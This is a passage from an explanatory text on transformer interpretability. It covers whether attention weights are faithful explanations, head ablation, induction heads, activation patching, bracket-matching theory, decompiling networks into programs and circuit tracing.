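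Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on recurrent networks that chose between two labels. One test gives all words equal weight. On two news tasks this lowered the score by less than one point out of 100, so it is unsurprising that other weights work there too. As they put it, "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". Another test retrains the model from different random starts to measure how much its weights vary. They varied a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the alternative weights found by Jain and Wallace less remarkable for those patients.

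The remaining tests use an adversary, a second model trained to match the first model's predictions while keeping its attention weights as different as possible. Its parameters have to work for every text, so it has much less freedom than a search on each text separately. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each set of weights to a simple model that sees every word in isolation. If the weights pick out important words, they should help that model too. Its scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, were:

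| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped on every task, so they aren't arbitrary. On three of the four tasks, the adversary's weights were much worse. But the adversaries still worked. On long film reviews, one scored 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original, even though its weights differed from the original's by more than half the maximum possible amount. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this should worry anyone who wants one true account of how a model reached its answer.

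Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the explanation is for. A plausible explanation gives people a reasonable account of a prediction, even if other accounts exist. A faithful explanation describes what actually produced the prediction. For faithfulness, the objections weaken Jain and Wallace's evidence, but their conclusion still largely holds on these tasks. It may hold less widely on others. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train adversaries that produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Either the weights are more tightly constrained on those tasks or the training method is too weak to find alternatives.

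Researchers can test faithfulness more directly by removing part of the input. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith deleted words in order of importance and recorded how soon the model's decision changed. Multiplying each attention weight by its gradient gave a better order than the weight alone. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still uses attention to explain a model that predicts which laws apply to a legal case, and tests the explanation by removing the sentences with the highest weights. If such a test is needed anyway, one may ask what the attention weights add. *Order in the Court* (2021) notes that Bastings and Filippova raised a similar question, because other methods already measure how much each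 input matters.

The 2019 experiments did not test transformers, but the problem of mixed vectors is at least as serious in BERT. After the first layer, the vector at "cabinet" can hold information about "keys". A head in layer 8 that attends to "cabinet" may be retrieving the subject's grammatical number, even though its attention map would look like a mistake.

### Removing heads

If a head's attention pattern shows what the head does, removing the head should damage that function. Clark and colleagues report that Michel, Levy and Neubig found in 2019 that they could remove many of BERT's heads. The same year, Elena Voita and colleagues found that translation models could lose many heads without much harm, and that the remaining heads mostly had recognisable roles, such as attending to neighbouring, grammatically related or rare words. Many of the heads nobody can interpret may therefore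 do little that needs explaining.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) cites a conflicting result by Kovaleva and colleagues. When Kovaleva's team disabled BERT's heads one at a time, the head that mattered most in each layer usually had no interpretable pattern. Wen's team suggest that the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Michel's and Kovaleva's teams kept the other heads fixed, whereas Voita's team trained the whole model further with a penalty on the number of heads, so the remaining heads could adapt.

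Both methods can give misleading results. If two heads carry the same information, removing either one has no effect, but removing both could severely hurt the model's performance. Further training avoids this problem, but it may also change what the remaining heads do, which would make their roles weaker evidence of how the original model works.

### Nested brackets without a stack

Wen and colleagues also proved that a transformer can solve a task perfectly with attention weights that reveal nothing about the task, which in their case is to continue a string of nested brackets. The usual method uses a stack, which stores each opening bracket and removes it when its partner arrives, so a closing bracket must match the one on top. An attention head that imitated a stack would put most of its weight on the last unmatched opening bracket, and earlier researchers had found heads like this.

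The theorem covers transformers with two layers and strings with a limited depth of nesting. The first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. In the second layer, let s(q, b) be the attention score that a closing bracket q gives to a bracket b. The balance condition is that for every matched pair,

s(q, open) − s(q, close) = a

where a can depend on the type and depth of the pair but not on q.

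The condition arises because a matched pair has no effect on what may follow. Before normalisation, the pair adds e^(s(q, open)) v_open + e^(s(q, close)) v_close to the output, where the v's are value vectors. If this sum were not zero, inserting "( )" a million times would add a million copies of it. After layer normalisation, almost nothing else would remain in the output, and the network could no longer determine which bracket was still open. Perfect prediction at every length therefore requires the two terms to cancel. Because the value vectors are fixed, the terms can cancel for every q only if s(q, open) − s(q, close) is always the same constant, a. Conversely, if the balance condition holds and the first layer's vectors are suitably independent, setting v_close = −e^a v_open makes every pair cancel, and a large enough MLP can then compute the correct prediction.

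Equal attention to every token satisfies the condition with a = 0. Suppose the input is a start token followed by "[" and two pairs of round brackets. Let the value vectors be (0, 0) for the start token, (1, 0) for "[", (0, 1) for "(" and (0, −1) for ")". Each of the six tokens gets a weight of 1/6. The two round pairs cancel, so the output is (1/6, 0), which points in the direction of "[". The network can then predict "]" correctly, even though its attention map is flat. Kobayashi's method wouldn't help either, because all five brackets contribute vectors of the same length and only their directions differ.

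Wen's team trained two-layer transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two types of bracket and up to four levels of nesting. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97 per cent accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't look like a stack. The patterns also varied with the models' random starting weights. On one test string, the average squared difference between two models' attention maps was about 2.2, compared with 2.85 for maps filled with random weights. When the team fixed the first layer in one simple form, the difference fell to 0.24. Much of the variation therefore seems to depend on how freely the first layer can change during training.

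As the theory also predicted, models that violated the balance condition more did worse on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Wen's team then penalized models during training whenever inserting matched brackets at the start of a string changed their predictions. This reduced the violations and improved accuracy on long strings. The balance condition therefore matters to how well the networks perform, although nobody could see it from the attention weights alone.

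An attention pattern that looks meaningful can be misleading. In a four-layer transformer trained to copy strings of brackets, some heads attended mainly to closing brackets. Copying doesn't require matching brackets, and the residual connections can carry each token straight to the output, even though the pattern looks like part of a matching method.

Inspecting a single weight matrix has a similar limit. Wen and colleagues proved that setting some weights to zero in a large random transformer can make it approximate either of two quite different smaller transformers, with any chosen matrix identical in both pruned versions. This result is further from practice because people don't normally build models this way.

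These results don't rule out understanding a particular network. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, researchers blocked attention to the last open bracket and found that the model did depend on it. Wen's team criticize methods that examine one component in isolation, and expect that researchers can still work out how a given model's components act together.

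## From observed patterns to mechanisms

Researchers test mechanisms by changing values inside a network and checking how its output changes. In an example described by Graichen and colleagues, Ferrando and Costa-jussà identified components that Gemma 2B, a small Google model, uses to match verbs with their subjects in English and Spanish. They then shifted the activations of those components on Spanish sentences in the direction of activations from English ones, and the predicted verbs switched between singular and plural.

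Intervention experiments test a mechanistic explanation's predictions about its components and the steps they carry out. If a head carries the information that "keys" is plural in "the keys to the cabinet", replacing its output should make "is" more probable than "are", while replacing the output of a random head in the same layer should not. Amnesic probing is also an intervention, but it removes a property from a whole layer and doesn't identify the steps that use it.

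### Where a head attends and what it moves

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, set out a way of taking a head apart that Elhage and colleagues developed in 2021. A head has query, key and value matrices, and its own share of the output matrix. Elhage's team noticed that these four matrices only ever act in pairs. Before scaling, the score that token i gives token j is

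xᵢ (W_Q W_Kᵀ) xⱼᵀ

and the head's output for token i is

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ xⱼ (W_V W_O)

where αᵢⱼ is the attention weight. The query-key product determines where the head attends, and the output-value product determines what it moves from there. Doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix changes nothing, so neither matrix means much by itself.

In the worked example near the start, the query matrix swapped a vector's two coordinates and the key matrix left them unchanged. The query-key product is therefore a swap, and a token gives high scores to tokens whose second coordinate matches its first, or whose first matches its second. The value matrix multiplied vectors by 10. Changing that to −10 would flip the sign of every output but leave the attention weights the same.

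This separation limits what one head can do. Suppose that in a one-layer model without MLPs, an earlier "salt" should make "pepper" more likely after "and", and "water" more likely after "in". A single head can attend to "salt" from either word, but it moves the same information each time. So it also makes "water" more likely after "and", and "pepper" more likely after "in", unless other heads correct it.

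### An induction head step by step

Elhage and colleagues also discovered the pair of heads, mentioned near the start, that continues a repeated pattern. They found the pair in transformers with two attention layers and no MLPs, and called the second head an induction head.

Take the text A B C A. A head in the first layer attends to the previous token and adds that token's identity to the current vector, in a separate set of coordinates. The induction head's query-key product then compares the current token with these added coordinates. Suppose a match scores 8 and everything else scores 0:

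| Position | Token | Added by the first head | Score from position 4 | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | nothing | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 2 | B | "the previous token was A" | 8 | 0.999 |
| 3 | C | "the previous token was B" | 0 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | A | "the previous token was C" | 0 | 0.0003 |

The output-value product copies the identity of the token at position 2 into the prediction, so the model predicts B. One ordinary attention layer isn't enough, because the key at position 2 has to contain information about position 1, and only a head in an earlier layer can put it there.

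We can use this account to make predictions that we couldn't make from an attention map of the second head. If the first head stopped working, all four scores would be 0 and each position would get a weight of 0.25. Two of the four tokens are A, so the model would now favour A over B.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wanted to study much larger models, whose weights are hard to analyse, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. An induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence (prefix matching) and raise the probability of the token it attends to (copying). Because the tokens are random, the model cannot rely on which words usually go together.

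### Evidence that induction heads matter

Olsson and colleagues suspected that induction heads do far more than repeat text, and that they account for most in-context learning. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and induction heads formed during the same period. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. One-layer models formed no induction heads and showed only a little in-context learning, with no abrupt rise.

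The models' errors changed in the same way. In the first paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which repeats an earlier name. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

This evidence is still correlational. Olsson and colleagues point out that models may be learning at that moment to combine layers in general, which would make induction heads possible along with many other mechanisms. To test the connection, they changed the architecture so that each key mixed the current token's key with the previous token's, in proportions learned during training. This gave each key the information about the previous token that the first head normally supplies. One-layer models then did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier.

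"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" reports experiments that removed attention heads from trained models, one at a time. In small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning seemed to come from induction heads. This is strong evidence for those models, but the paper has no such experiments for its largest models and rates the evidence there as mostly correlational.

Crosbie and Shutova filled part of this gap by testing Llama-3-8B (1,024 heads) and InternLM2-20B (2,304 heads). They ranked the heads by prefix matching on random tokens and replaced the output of the top 1 per cent with its average over ordinary text. In one task, the models saw ten labelled examples and had to decide whether four letters followed a pattern like X H X H. In another, the models saw twenty examples and sorted word pairs such as "grape shark" into four types by the categories of the two words.

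| Change to the model | Letters, Llama (%) | Letters, InternLM (%) | Word pairs, Llama (%) | Word pairs, InternLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 77.3 |
| Top 1% of induction heads removed | 59.7 | 73.4 | 55.2 | 67.9 |
| Only the induction pattern blocked in those heads | 65.3 | 72.1 | 59.8 | 65.4 |
| Random 1% of heads removed, from the same layers | 85.9 | 86.9 | 76.5 | 76.8 |

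Guessing would score 50 per cent on the letters and 25 per cent on the word pairs. The third row is the most informative because the heads kept working, except that tokens could not attend to whatever had followed similar tokens earlier. Blocking this attention hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, or slightly more, so the heads matter largely because of the induction pattern. The word-pair results also suggest that the heads can match categories as well as identical tokens.

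Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples in the prompt improved accuracy on ordinary language tasks, compared with none. For recognising subjective sentences, removing 1 per cent of Llama's heads cut this improvement by 64 per cent if they were induction heads and by 12 per cent if they were chosen at random. Detecting hate speech was an exception. They didn't try blocking only the induction pattern on these tasks. They also note that such experiments can't show that induction heads are the only mechanism at work.

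*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning mainly to function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task, rather than to induction heads. Because some heads score highly on both measures, the experiments removed function-vector heads that were not among the top 2 per cent of induction heads, and vice versa. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the two groups, so some of the damage they measured may come from heads that do both jobs. The disagreement is also partly about what counts as in-context learning, since a head that helps predict the 500th token of a text may not help a model learn a task from ten examples.

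### Activation patching

Replacing a head's output with an average can push a network into a state it never normally reaches. Activation patching avoids much of this problem by taking the replacement from another real text. For example, we can run a left-to-right model on "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet" and store every head's output. We then run the plural phrase again, replacing one head's output with its output from the singular phrase. The two phrases should differ as little as possible apart from the property of interest, and their tokens must line up.

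Suppose the model's score for "are" is 3 points higher than its score for "is" in the plural sentence, and 2 points lower in the singular one. We patch one head at the last word, "cabinet", and the lead of "are" falls from 3 to −1. This drop is 4 of the 5 points separating the two sentences, so the patch has 80 per cent of the effect of changing the subject. If patching another head lowers the lead only to 2.9, that patch has 2 per cent of the effect.

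We can also patch the plural output into the singular sentence. The first experiment tests whether the model needs the head's plural output to produce "are", while the second tests whether that output is enough. The results can differ if, for example, two heads both carry the plural. Patching either one into the singular sentence might then be enough, although the model doesn't need both.

To trace a mechanism, a researcher repeats the patching for other components and positions. If patching the vector at "keys" affects the output in early layers and patching the vector at "cabinet" affects it in later ones, a head somewhere in between has probably moved the information from "keys" to "cabinet". That head's query-key product may then explain why it attended to "keys".

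Wang and colleagues used a related method to find heads in GPT-2 small that complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom were in the café, and Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". Crosbie and Shutova report that Wang's group replaced activations with their averages over versions of the sentence with random names. The averages keep the form of the sentence but remove the information about who is who, so a drop in performance points to heads that carry it.

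### Whether masked-word models parse

Probes recover approximate parse trees from BERT, but BERT could be computing something that only correlates with them. In *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?*, Zhao, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) studied this question theoretically, using text produced by a probabilistic grammar. Such a grammar builds sentences by applying rules such as "a noun phrase becomes an article and a noun", each with a fixed probability.

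The inside-outside algorithm, a standard method for such grammars, computes inside and outside probabilities. The inside probability is the chance that a phrase of a given type produces a given stretch of words. If 40 per cent of noun phrases consist of an article and a noun, "the" makes up 60 per cent of articles, and "cabinet" makes up 0.1 per cent of nouns, the inside probability of "the cabinet" as a noun phrase is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.00024. For longer phrases, the algorithm adds up the probabilities of every way of splitting the phrase in two. The outside probability is the chance of producing the rest of the sentence around a phrase of that type.

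A model can use these probabilities to predict a missing word. The outside probabilities measure how well each word class fits the gap, and the grammar gives the probability of each word within a class. Multiplying the two, adding over the classes and rescaling gives the exact probability that each word fills the gap. Zhao and colleagues used this to prove that, if a grammar of this kind generated the text, the inside-outside algorithm achieves the lowest possible loss on BERT's main training task.

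They also built a transformer that runs the algorithm. Its first set of layers computes the inside probabilities, with each layer handling phrases one word longer than the layer before. To compute the inside probability of a phrase from word i to word j, a head at i attends only to j, and the dot product of their vectors adds up all the ways to split the phrase. A second set of layers then computes the outside probabilities.

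A grammar extracted from newspaper text has about 1,600 types of phrase and word. For sentences of 25 words, the construction needs about 50 layers of 1,600 heads each and vectors of length 80,000. Zhao's team then cut this to 15 heads per layer and vectors of length 1,000 by keeping only the most common types and letting several types share a head. The reduced version's trees scored 71 on a scale where 100 means every phrase is right, compared with 79 for the full algorithm and less than 40 for a simple rule that always branches to the right.

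The smaller construction has 15 attention heads, close to BERT-base's 12, and BERT-large's vectors have length 1,024. But the construction needs 50 layers for a 25-word sentence, while BERT-large has 24, and it replaces softmax with a different function. The result makes it plausible that BERT parses approximately, but doesn't show that BERT's layers are organised this way.

Zhao and colleagues also trained masked-word models on text generated by the grammar. This text lacks the clues that meaning normally gives about syntax, and Maudslay and Cotterell had found that probes did much worse without them, on grammatical nonsense. Probes still recovered reasonable trees, along with information correlated with the probabilities that the algorithm computes. This correlation is more specific evidence than trees alone, but it doesn't show that the models use these probabilities to predict words.

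### Turning a trained transformer into a program

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for rewriting a small, trained GPT-2-style transformer as a program whose operations correspond to attention and MLPs. If layer normalisation acts as a fixed linear step, which is often approximately true, the first version of the program computes exactly what the network does.

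This version is unreadable because it has a separate variable for every path through the network. On the task of finding the most frequent character in a string, a transformer with one layer of four heads became a program of 56 lines, and one with four such layers became a program of 16,201,616 lines. The method then removes the parts that hardly affect the output and tries to replace the remaining matrices with simple operations, such as checking whether two tokens are equal. Both programs shrank to the same three lines, which count the characters by averaging them and choose the most common.

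The team counted a result as a success if the short program matched the network's full output on at least 90 per cent of inputs. They trained on strings of up to 50 tokens and tested on strings of up to 150. They extracted a program for all eight algorithmic tasks where a network handled the longer strings, and for 9 of 14 formal languages. They failed on all six problems where the networks had not learned to handle longer strings.

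The program for copying a string without repeated tokens has the same two steps as the induction head in the worked example. It first records the token before each position, then finds the position whose recorded token matches the current one. Researchers did not have to decide in advance to look for this pattern. Small transformers learned the same kind of lookup in the tests by Altabaa and colleagues, although C-RASP had predicted that they would fail.

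A program for brackets nested up to four deep is even simpler. It gives every token the same attention weight and compares the resulting averages. After a start token and "(()", the shares are 0.25 for the start token, 0.5 for "(" and 0.25 for ")". The difference between the bracket shares equals the start token's share, so one bracket is still open. The program then allows either kind of bracket but not the end of the string. Wen and colleagues had proved that bracket matching is possible with a flat attention map, and this program is a trained example of it.

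These programs are better evidence for a mechanism than a theorem about what some transformer could compute, because Huang and colleagues derived them from trained weights and tested what happened when they removed parts. But a program that agrees with the network on 90 per cent of inputs may still be wrong about the rest, and the networks were tiny. The team doubts that a whole language model could be reduced to a short program, though parts of one might be.

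*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) takes the opposite approach and compiles a hand-written program into a transformer. Researchers then know the mechanism before they start and can check whether an interpretation recovers it. But a compiled transformer contains only the parts its program needs, so it is probably easier to interpret than a trained one.

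### Tracing circuits through attention

*Circuit Tracing* describes a method for graphing the steps behind a single answer from a large language model. The method replaces the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a more interpretable substitute, made of features that are active on only a few tokens at a time. The graph's nodes are features, and its links show how much each feature influences later ones.

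The graphs simplify attention by holding its weights fixed at their values for the given text. This makes each head a linear operation, so its contributions are easy to add up, but it keeps only the output-value part of the head and discards the query-key part. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains that this can make a graph useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong link from the first "Sally" to the answer but does not show why the model attended to that word.

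Kamath's team restored the missing part by breaking down the attention scores. A score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector, so if each vector is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features. Suppose the query contains one feature for "a name should come next" and another for "aunt or uncle", and the key contains one for "a name" and another for "name of an aunt or uncle". If the two name features contribute 2, the two aunt-or-uncle features contribute 3, and the other two pairs contribute nothing, the score is 5, and 60 per cent of it comes from the match on aunts and uncles.

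The heads that retrieved "Sally" did attend both to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already moved the information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally", as the first head does in the worked example. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle feature from the keys of the important heads, the model predicted generic names for aunts instead of repeating "Sally".

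When the first sentence contained "Aunt Mary Sue" and the text ended with "Aunt Mary", the heads also matched "Mary" with a feature for "the token after Mary". This is the textbook induction mechanism, and it worked alongside the match on aunts and uncles. Attention in a real model can therefore have several causes at once, even on a very simple text.

In a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the relevant heads attended to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature. Kamath's team tested this by weakening the feature on the right option and adding it to a wrong one. Such experiments give good evidence about individual prompts but don't show how often the same mechanism operates on others.

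Explaining a token's score does not fully explain its attention weight, because softmax makes each weight depend on the other tokens' scores too. A token with a score of 5 gets most of the weight if the others score 0, but very little if another scores 10. The method gives scores for every token, but researchers still have to search by hand for the features that keep another token's score low. Breaking vectors into features also leaves part of them unexplained.

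Several newer methods look for the causes of attention more directly. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) search for low-dimensional signals that earlier components write into token vectors and that make a later head attend to a token. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* extends this approach to find circuits from one run of the model, without a replacement model or patching. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) divides the space shared by queries and keys into interpretable parts. Its method can measure how much of an attention score each part contributes and how much remains unexplained.

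### More than one circuit

A circuit that passes an intervention test may not be the only one behind a behaviour. *Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) found redundant paths in GPT-2 when tracing the circuit for sentences like the one about Anna and Tom. In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues had to change between 3 and 10 per cent of the model's heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to a token, a later head attends to it instead. When they held the other heads' attention weights fixed, they had to change fewer than half as many heads.

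An intervention with no effect doesn't prove that a head is irrelevant. An intervention that changes the model's behaviour is more informative, but it shows only that the component contributes under the test's conditions. It doesn't rule out other routes to the same behaviour.

Different networks can also solve the same task differently. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs for copying strings in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. One stores information about groups of three tokens through an MLP step, while the other uses only attention. For brackets nested up to 2 or 12 deep, the networks weighted opening and closing brackets unequally and needed a more complicated calculation than the one for depth 4. Changing a network's random start could also change its program, though the programs were often similar.

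The results for induction heads generalize only partly. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found heads with strong prefix matching in all eight small models. But removing the top one clearly reduced copying in only some of them, and the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Other induction heads may have compensated, since only one was removed. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads at once. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters then fell to chance on artificial sequences, while one with 3 billion got much worse but stayed above chance. Either larger models have other mechanisms for this task or the method for finding induction heads missed some.

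One reply to these objections is to describe mechanisms more abstractly. In the copying task, the relevant token can be anywhere in the text, so an ordinary circuit diagram needs a link from every position, and each text length needs a new diagram. Huang's program replaces them with one instruction to find the token that followed the current one earlier in the text. Two networks might use different heads to carry out that instruction and still have the same mechanism at this level of description. The explanation covers more networks and inputs, but it no longer identifies which head to remove.

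Researchers also lack common standards for testing such claims. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shared framework for evaluating mechanistic explanations and cites recent demands that claims about mechanisms be falsifiable and reproducible. It leaves open when making a model safe requires understanding a mechanism, and whether current methods are enough.

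### What 337 articles add up to

Graichen and colleagues' review of this work on grammar covers 337 articles and 3,074 separate results, 30 per cent of which concern BERT alone. Only 13 per cent of the studies compare models that read in both directions with left-to-right ones, so it is hard to know whether a finding applies to transformers in general or is specific to BERT's way of reading and training.

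The review finds that 81 per cent of the work uses only observational methods. The probing studies' 85 per cent success rate is also weaker evidence than it looks of how well models use grammar. If probing success reflected this, we would expect it to vary across kinds of grammar as model performance does. But probes succeed about equally often on all kinds, while models do much better on some than on others. For instance, the median model scores above 85 per cent on English agreement tests but below 75 per cent on tests of where words like "any" can appear.

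Researchers seem to have taken the criticism of probes seriously. The number of probing studies on models that read in both directions fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, after Belinkov's critique appeared in a journal. But Graichen's team classifies any study of a model's internal workings as mechanistic, and many of these studies only observe those workings, so the work in this category is not necessarily causal.

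Of the 140 mechanistic papers, 79 per cent report clear evidence of grammatical knowledge, though positive results are probably easier to publish. The team had hoped to combine the papers' findings about mechanisms, but the papers used more than 80 methods. Sorting them by method and grammatical phenomenon left groups that were too small and too varied to compare, so the team could not assemble a general account of how transformers use grammatical knowledge.
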